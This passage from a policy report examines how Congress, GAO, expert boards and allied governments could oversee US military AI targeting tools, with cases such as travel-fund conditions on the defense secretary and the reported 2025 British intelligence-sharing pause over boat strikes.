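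GAO cannot make the Pentagon act. It recommended that the department give the council a charter and address its staff shortage, and the department agreed to both. But the department had also partly agreed with three recommendations about its AI workforce from an earlier GAO review, and those were still open in May 2026. GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out the earlier recommendations. Congress took a similar step when it limited funding for the Pentagon's plan to link sensors and commanders, which GAO had criticised. Its response to the new suggestion will be a fair test of how it uses such reports.

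### Holding back the secretary's travel money

Congress can also withhold money until the Pentagon answers. The 2026 defense act let the Office of the Secretary of Defense spend "not more than 75 percent" of that year's travel money until Secretary Hegseth met a list of demands. The armed services committees wanted unedited video of the strikes on alleged drug boats and the orders behind them, according to NewsNation's *Frustrated lawmakers hit Hegseth with ultimatum over boat strike videos*. Hegseth also had to produce overdue quarterly reports and a report on the lessons of the war in Ukraine, Deseret News reported. The Pentagon also had to comply with its duty to keep the defense committees informed, according to a summary by House Armed Services Committee Democrats (2025).

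The Pentagon had already briefed members on the strikes at least 13 times, but they still had questions. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, supported the clause as a way to show that Congress was "an independent branch". Ralph Norman, a South Carolina Republican, thought it unnecessary because he considered Hegseth honest.

The clause appears to have had limited success. Hegseth refused to release the full video of the September strike to the public (Fox News, *Hegseth says Pentagon will not release full, unedited video*), and Senate Republicans blocked a separate bill from Adam Schiff that would have forced him to release it. In June 2026 senators were again demanding unedited video of boat strikes and several overdue reports. It is not publicly known which of the original items the Pentagon had delivered by then, or whether Hegseth's office ever reached the spending limit.

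The limit was also slow to take effect. The fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September, so an office that spent its travel money evenly would not have reached 75 per cent until the end of June. After that, Hegseth could have cut back on travel for three months and started the next year with new money.

The Senate committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 would lower the limit to 25 per cent, which an office that spent evenly through the year would reach by the end of December. Hegseth would have to hand over unredacted investigations, with the supporting documents, into several strikes that harmed civilians, including the Minab strike, which killed more than 165 people, and three strikes in Yemen in April 2025. ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was believed to have finished the Minab investigation in May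 but had not sent it to Congress by 18 June. Senators from both parties backed the clause, and Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026) interpreted it as a sign of frustration in both parties. The negotiators may have changed or dropped the clause in December.

The Minab clause shows that members of both parties will demand records when many people have died and the press has reported it. It is weaker evidence that they would fight for an overdue table of error rates. A member who wants the military to adopt AI faster may also be reluctant to hold up money for an AI programme. Withholding travel money avoids that problem, since it inconveniences the secretary without affecting units in the field.

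For a routine AI report, Congress could instead withhold part of the money for buying more copies of the tool. Units could keep using the copies they had, and the office that wanted more would have a reason to finish the report. The clause would need to list the figures Congress wants, or the Pentagon could send a vague report and still receive the money.

### What the reports cost

If all 1,400 of the Pentagon's reports took 200 hours each, as Michael estimated for one of his, they would occupy about 140 full-time employees. That is a small share of a department with hundreds of thousands of civilian staff, but the work may fall on the few people who understand a subject. If the three people in the responsible AI posts each spent 200 hours on a report, each would have five fewer weeks to help units test their models.

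Congress adds reports more readily than it removes them, although both chambers' defence bills for 2027 would repeal some. The House bill would eliminate about 40 reporting requirements, according to Field, or about 3 per cent of the 2020 total. The Senate bill would repeal dozens of older provisions but also add many reports and travel restrictions. Dropping a report that nobody uses helps oversight because it frees the people who write it for other work and leaves committee staff less to search through. Before removing one, a committee should ask its staff when they last used it and whether another report depends on its data.

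Some AI reports would take agencies little work because they already have the information. The Pentagon is exempt from the yearly AI inventories that civilian agencies must submit, so when GAO reviewed generative AI at 12 agencies in 2025, it had inventories from only 11. But Pentagon officials told GAO that the department had 378 uses of AI, so they must have had some way of counting them. A list with a sentence describing each use would be much more useful to a committee than the total.

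### Ways to build expertise

Congress gave up much of its technical help in 1995. The new Republican majority in the House cut committee staff by about a third, and Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on science since 1972. Reformers have proposed several ways to rebuild this capacity.

One option is a joint House and Senate committee on AI with permanent staff. It could follow the whole targeting process, whereas the armed services and intelligence committees now each oversee part of it. Congress had a similar committee for nuclear technology, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, from 1946 to 1977. That committee had a legal right to be "fully and currently informed" long before the intelligence committees did, and its members became experts. But it also came to promote the nuclear industry it was supposed to oversee. An AI committee whose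 members joined because they wanted to beat China could likewise end up promoting the AI industry.

The existing committees would also resist giving up their powers. A more realistic model is the Joint Committee on Taxation, whose permanent economists and lawyers serve both parties while other committees write the tax laws. A similar AI staff could read the Pentagon's reports for all the committees that receive them, and would stay when a chair retired or the majority changed.

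Reviving the Office of Technology Assessment would be legally simple, because Congress never repealed the law that created it and would only have to fund it. The office has relevant experience, since its 1988 study of President Reagan's planned missile defence system warned that the software might fail catastrophically the first time the United States used it in a war. Studies of this kind took a long time, so a revived office would suit questions such as how to test a targeting model before a war, but would be little help with an incident report that arrived a few days before a hearing.

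GAO could start soonest, since it already has technical staff and auditors with security clearances. So far it has mostly examined how agencies manage AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), for example, recommends that agencies including the Pentagon collect and apply the lessons of earlier purchases. In a technical audit, GAO would go further by checking a random sample of a tool's recommendations itself and comparing the error rate it finds with the one the Pentagon reported.

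Speed would be a problem here too. GAO's review of responsible AI ran from September 2024 to October 2026, and when it was published, the council had been meeting again for 14 months. A targeting model could go through several versions in that time. Congress could ask for a narrower audit of one or two tools every six months, with a short classified report on each. It would also have to make GAO's access to intelligence agencies explicit, because the CIA has long resisted GAO audits.

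The last proposal is an expert board modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member body in the executive branch that reviews counterterrorism programmes. The existing board's record shows that Congress can act on expert findings about secret technology. After Edward Snowden's leaks exposed the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, the board examined the programme with full access to classified material. In 2014 it reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year. The board was not the first to alert Congress to the programme, but its report gave members a credible answer to the government's claim that the programme was essential.

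A President can easily disable such a body. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left one Republican and no quorum, so it could no longer open investigations or issue reports as a board. Two of the three sued. A district court ruled in their favour that May, but the appeals court in Washington suspended the ruling.

Congress could protect an AI board from dismissal by placing it in the legislative branch alongside GAO, whose head serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the President. But the board would probably have more trouble getting classified information, because the executive would treat its members as outsiders. The law creating it would have to specify which test results, logs and legal reviews agencies must show it, and how quickly.

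## Could reporting to allies do part of the work?

Some foreign officials already see secret American systems that most members of Congress cannot. In 2019 the head of Cyber Command testified that his staff included officials from some of the other Five Eyes countries. The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which have shared intelligence closely for decades. *Secrecy Surrogates* (Deeks, 2020) cites this testimony as evidence that foreign allies can check the executive's secret work, as Congress and the courts are supposed to.

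Allies want accurate intelligence because they act on it themselves, and they worry about legality because their own courts and parliaments may later examine what they did. Her argument therefore does not depend on allies caring about American democracy. They can also withhold things Washington wants, such as intelligence or the use of their territory, airspace and computer networks. Congress usually has to pass a law to cut off a programme's money, while an ally can stop sending data the same day.

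Allies have sometimes used this position to question American conclusions. When the United States blamed Iran for attacks on two oil tankers in 2019, some hesitated to agree. Britain and Germany also doubted that they needed to ban equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, although the National Security Agency had shared intelligence about the risks. The United States did not change its view in either case, but it had to defend that view to foreign services that had their own evidence and analysts.

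Deeks expects something similar with AI. She writes in Just Security that allies probably know something about the tools the US military is building or using, and that they have leverage wherever the military needs their help. NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025, so some allied officers can learn from experience how such software behaves.

### Conditions on shared intelligence

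An ally can impose conditions without refusing to cooperate. In *Intelligence Communities, Peer Constraints, and the Law*, Deeks (2016) describes how, before giving the United States certain intelligence about terrorism suspects, Britain asked for assurances, including that Americans would not use it to kill them. US officials also dropped some plans for renditions, secret transfers of suspects between countries, after Britain's Security Service expressed concern.

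Germany tightened its rules on sharing intelligence with the United States after a drone strike. German officials had told the Americans about a German citizen in Pakistan who boasted of planning a suicide attack, and had passed on his phone number and the address of a café he visited. The United States reportedly used this information to kill him. Germany's interior ministry then told the domestic intelligence service to stop supplying information that could help Americans locate and attack German citizens. Germany let the United States use other intelligence it shared to arrest suspects, but not to kill them.

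Such a condition would be harder to enforce on data used to train an AI model. An official can attach "arrest only" to a phone number, and the warning can stay with the number. But suppose Britain supplied drone images and the Pentagon used them to train its missile-launcher detector. The images would influence everything the model did afterwards, including its part in strikes that Britain considered unlawful, and engineers might have to retrain the model to remove that influence. So before sending the images, Britain would need to decide whether anyone could use them for training.

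Allies have also approved individual targets. During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, Deeks writes, a government with a narrow reading of the laws of war could block a target that others would have accepted. Reviewing each target would be almost impossible with a tool that nominated 1,000 a day, because at five minutes per target, every government would need about 83 hours of staff time a day. Allies would instead have to agree beforehand on which targets the tool could look for and how people would check them.

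### What an ally would need to know

An ally would need much of the information that a report to Congress should contain, but for a narrower decision. Britain, for example, would want to know whether its images or airbases would contribute to a particular kind of strike. Congress has to judge the AI tool wherever the United States uses it and decide whether to keep paying for it.

| Information | What an ally needs before it helps | What Congress needs |
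|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether its help will lead to arrests, strikes or something else | The same for every use, plus the cost and the alternatives |
| Test results | Error rates on its own data and where its forces will operate | Error rates everywhere the United States uses the tool |
| Human role | Whether its own officers can reject a target | How long reviewers take, and how often they reject targets, across all units |
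| Legal review | Whether the use fits the ally's treaties and court rulings | Whether it fits US law, including protections for Americans |
| Incident history | Mistakes or unlawful uses that could recur in the joint operation | All serious incidents and what officials did about them |

Allies may also need reports earlier than Congress does. A report after a strike can help Congress change the law or next year's budget, but it is too late for an ally that wanted to stay out of the strike.

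Allies need legal information partly because of international law. Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* explains that a state can share responsibility for another state's unlawful act if it helps while knowing the circumstances and the same legal obligation binds both states. Sending a boat's location could count as help if the recipient then unlawfully attacked the boat.

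This rule could also discourage an ally from asking questions. Not every mistaken strike is unlawful, but if Britain had read a history of repeated strikes on buses, it would find it harder to claim ignorance after the next one. A government that expected to help anyway might therefore prefer not to read that history.

Even a government willing to report to its allies would need good records. If one of the 179 data sources in Maven's Middle East version came from Britain, officials could not tell the British government which strikes had relied on it unless the system logged the sources behind each recommendation.

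### The reported British pause of 2025

The best-known recent case concerned strikes on boats, not AI. Britain has intelligence assets in its Caribbean territories and for years helped the United States find vessels suspected of carrying drugs so that the US Coast Guard could stop them and detain their crews. In September 2025, the US military began striking such boats. Bertrand (2025) reported for CNN, in *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns*, that Britain soon stopped sending this intelligence because it believed the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit. Her unnamed sources said the pause had begun more than a month before her report of 11 November. They added that Canada would keep working with the Coast Guard but did not want its intelligence used to target boats for deadly strikes.

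Downing Street did not deny the report at first, according to Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes*. Reuters' *Rubio denies reporting that UK cut off intel sharing over boat strikes* says that Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called it a "false story" the next day and said Britain had not raised concerns with him. Asked about the subject in the House of Lords in December (Hansard 2025), Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, said that Rubio and the British foreign secretary had both "dismissed recent reports", according to the transcript on Westminster Brief.

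Despite these denials, the pause is credible, though unconfirmed. Rubio also said that nothing had "impeded" American operations, which could be true even if Britain had stopped sending data. Parallel Parliament's *Drugs* (2025) shows that when a member of Parliament asked directly whether the sharing had ceased, a minister referred to an answer given on 3 November, eight days before the CNN report.

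If Britain did suspend intelligence sharing, that did not stop the strikes. US officials thought the loss of British information would not seriously harm their operations, according to The Week's *UK, Colombia halt intel to US over boat attacks*. Colombia, whose president also ordered a suspension, had much more leverage. By one congressman's figures, it had supplied about 85 per cent of the usable intelligence of the US-led task force against drug smuggling. Yet the death toll from the strikes rose from 76 at the time of the CNN report to more than 200 by June 2026 (Briceño, 2026, *Fact-checking U.S. military boat strikes in the Caribbean and Pacific*).

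Britain did not separate itself completely from the campaign either. Overton (2026), in *UK military personnel served on US warships during Caribbean strikes*, found from defence ministry records that British personnel were aboard US Navy vessels in the region at the time. They did not necessarily take part in a strike, but their presence made the British position harder to explain.

The case also shows how little Congress may learn of an ally's objection. On 20 November two senior Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee asked the director of national intelligence whether the reports were true. Although their committee had the strongest claim to know, their letter (Himes and Castro, 2025) relied on public sources, namely CNN, a social media post by Colombia's president and newspaper interviews with the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services. The Dutch officials had said they were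 sharing less with the United States, and one mentioned concern about human rights violations.

### Channels that already exist

NATO has common principles for military AI but weak means of checking whether members follow them. In 2021 the allies agreed that their AI should be lawful, accountable, explainable, reliable and governable, and that they would work to reduce bias. A review board of national representatives, set up to help put the principles into practice, first met in 2023 and began work on a certification standard. A common standard would let an ally compare an American tool with its own. But the board mainly advises, and it does not audit members' own targeting systems. Patel points out that even countries that support banning fully autonomous weapons have made only vague commitments.

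The Five Eyes countries have a council for the bodies that review their intelligence agencies. Its American member is the inspector general of the intelligence community; the congressional committees are not members. Members compare methods and discuss common problems, which could help a small office learn how to audit a language model. But each reviewer has legal powers only over its own country's agencies. For example, a British reviewer could check what Britain sent for a joint operation but could not demand the Pentagon's record of the strike that followed.

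Reviewers in Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland each investigated how their own country's services exchanged data on foreign fighters, but secrecy rules kept them from discussing the classified details with one another. In a joint statement in 2018, they warned that oversight could stop at national borders even when the data crossed them. An AI system that combined several allies' data would raise the same problem.

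Some national oversight bodies have begun to examine automated analysis. The Dutch review committee reported in 2022 on tools that the intelligence services used to search large amounts of online information, and found the legal safeguards inadequate. Canada's review agency studied how border officials screened air passengers, partly with automated rules, and found that the officials could not always justify the indicators they used. In Britain, a technology panel advises the judges who oversee surveillance. This work shows that outsiders with access can ask useful questions about software without publishing secrets, though none of it tests an American targeting model.

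Foreign oversight has occasionally revealed American conduct as well. A British parliamentary committee described US detention practices in its reports, and a British court made the British government publish seven paragraphs about the alleged mistreatment of a detainee, Binyam Mohamed. The United States had warned that disclosure could harm intelligence sharing. Deeks notes that this exposure may make intelligence services behave more carefully, but it also gives the United States a reason to tell a closely supervised ally less.

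The White House has created no new channel for telling allies about American AI. The public text of NSPM-11 orders a strategy for working with allies on foreign AI threats and sharing findings about those threats, but it does not require agencies to tell them how well US systems work.

### Why allies are unreliable overseers

Allies have their own reasons for speaking up or staying quiet. Deeks gives the example of a government that knows the United States has misjudged a terrorist cell but says nothing, because the mistake will lead to the detention of someone it dislikes. An ally could similarly ignore a targeting tool's errors if the tool mostly struck the ally's enemies.

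Deeks also accepts that foreign governments are not accountable to American voters. She would welcome their questions about whether an operation is lawful and whether the intelligence is accurate, since Americans of either party should want good answers to both. She is more wary of letting allies influence policy. Germany would be helping American officials do their job if it proved that a model often mistook buses for launchers, but using access to its airbases to bargain over whom the United States should regard as an enemy would give it a say in a decision that belongs to Americans.

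Dependence on Washington is a more practical limit. Intelligence Online's *Louise Sandher-Jones face à la dépendance du renseignement militaire britannique* (2026) describes British military intelligence's reliance on American data as part of the country's greatest strategic dilemma since 1945. A service that needs this data daily will hesitate to refuse a request. Deeks finds that allies have most influence when the United States needs help quickly and cannot get it elsewhere. A country with the only airfield within range could insist on seeing test results, but a country supplying one of 179 data feeds probably could not. In the case of the boat strikes, Rubio said the United States was not "asking anyone to help", according to gCaptain's *Rubio Dismisses Criticism of U.S. Caribbean Strikes at G7 Meeting*.

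Cooperation can weaken legal limits. Deeks cites a report that German intelligence officers at a joint counterterrorism base could read German police information that they could not legally access at home. Two agencies could do something similar with AI if each ran its model on data that the other was not allowed to search.

Even if an ally finds a fault, secrecy rules may keep Congress from learning about it. Intelligence services commonly share material on the condition that the recipient not pass it on without permission. If Britain tested the launcher detector and sent the Pentagon a list of the detector's mistakes, the Pentagon might tell a committee that it could not release the list. Allies have little incentive to press for openness, Deeks writes, and the executive decides what to show them. The two governments could reduce the problem by agreeing beforehand to let each country's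 cleared overseers read test results and incident reports from joint systems.

Congress could also require a short notice whenever an ally refused or restricted help with an AI-assisted operation because it doubted that the system was lawful or reliable. The committees would need only the name of the system, what the ally had restricted and any reason it gave, not the ally's intelligence. They could then ask the Pentagon for its own records. The executive branch would probably object that the notice revealed confidential diplomacy, and an ally that feared publicity might stop giving its reasons.
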